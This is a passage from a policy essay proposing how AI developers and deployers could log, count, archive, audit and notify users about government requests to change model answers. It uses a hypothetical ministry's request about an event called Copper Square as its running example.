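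The developer could keep a second register for changes that no official requested. A change would need an entry whenever the people who approved it gave a law, or a government's likely reaction, as a reason. Each entry would have the same fields as the main form, except that the law would replace the requesting body. The Santa Clara Principles again offer a precedent, since they call on platforms to identify any of their own rules that reflect local law. The register would still miss subjects that staff avoid out of habit.

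A developer that received no requests should still file a report, known as a nil return. Otherwise nobody can tell a year without requests from a year in which the company didn't look. A bare zero can mean several things. OpenAI's zero for the EU in 2025, for instance, covered only binding orders under two articles of one law. A useful nil return would read something like: "From January to June we found no requests to change our models' answers. We searched our government portal, the messages of our policy staff and our public contracts in 40 countries. We did not search private telephones." If secrecy law prevents a full answer, the developer should leave the total blank rather than enter zero.

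### Counts, an archive, user notices and an audit

A developer could use one log for four kinds of disclosure. It would give the Copper Square request a reference number when the letter arrived, and use that number each time it disclosed the request.

Twice a year, the developer would publish counts of government requests by country, state body, channel, model stage and decision. The report can be short. For EU countries, Automattic gives the number of takedown requests, the share it complied with, the share involving content that broke its own rules and the median response time, and it describes some recent examples. An AI developer would list the stage of the model instead of the type of post.

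The developer would also send the ministry's letter to a public archive such as Lumen, with personal details removed. The archive shouldn't depend on voluntary submissions, which a company can stop abruptly, as Twitter did. A legal duty to deposit requests would be more reliable, with a placeholder for any text the developer can't lawfully publish.

The notice would appear with the answer. For Copper Square it might read, "At the request of a government, this model avoids one common description of this event." A link with the reference number would lead to the full entry. The developer should write this text rather than let the model generate it, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up. The developer should also show notices only when it knows that a government was involved, or users would learn to ignore them.

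Finally, an auditor would check whether the log is complete and could estimate how many requests are missing. Suppose the log contains 60 requests, and the auditor independently finds 40 in emails, calendars and contracts. If 30 of those 40 are also in the log, the log has captured about 75% of the requests, which suggests a true total of 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. This assumes that requests missing from the log are as likely as logged ones to turn up in the auditor's search. Calls that left no record break this assumption, so the true total could well be higher. Governments could make the check easier by publishing their own figures, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend.

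| Layer | What it adds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic counts | How often each government asks, and how often the developer agrees | Readers can't tell whether the letter is a rare event or one of hundreds |
| Archived requests | The ministry's own words | Readers depend on the developer's summary, which may make censorship sound like a factual correction |
| Notice in the answer | A warning to the person affected, at the time | A student in Canada reads "incident" and has no reason to look for a report |
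| Auditor's check | Requests that the developer failed to log or chose to omit | Nobody can trust a low total or a nil return |

The audit matters most because the other three layers depend on the same log. If an employee never records the ministry's call, the count will be too low, the archive will have no document and the user will see no notice. Comparing the three would not reveal the mistake, since all of them would omit the call. An audit alone would not be enough, because the auditor could confirm that the log was accurate without the public learning what the ministry wanted.

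### When one company builds the model and another offers it

Many people use a model through a company that didn't build it. Ranking Digital Rights calls such a company a deployer. In its draft indicators for generative AI, it asks deployers to name the underlying model, describe their changes to it and explain how they checked the supplier's work. The Global Network Initiative makes deployers responsible for telling users about government restrictions. The Oversight Board wants developers to pass information to their business customers in standard documents, such as model cards. These duties are compatible if the company that receives a request reports it and the company that changes the model or product reports the change.

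Suppose the information ministry asks the maker of a homework app to have it call Copper Square an "incident", and the maker adds an instruction to do so. The maker should report both the request and the change. The model's developer may not know about either, because it can't always see what deployers add to its model. If the maker forwards the request to the developer and the developer retrains the model, both companies should report, using the same reference number so that readers don't count the request twice.

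If the ministry writes only to the developer, the app's maker has no request to report, but its users still get the altered answers. The developer should therefore send every deployer the entry and the text of the notice, and require deployers by contract to display the notice. Large deployers could reasonably be required to ask their supplier for this information before each new version. Small firms should only have to pass on what they receive.

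A cloud company that hosts the model would follow the same rule. If officials persuade it to add a filter, it should report the filter even though the model hasn't changed.

Models with downloadable weights leave one gap in reporting. A local company that retrains such a model for the ministry should report as the developer of the new version, but if the ministry retrains the model itself, no company has anything to report.
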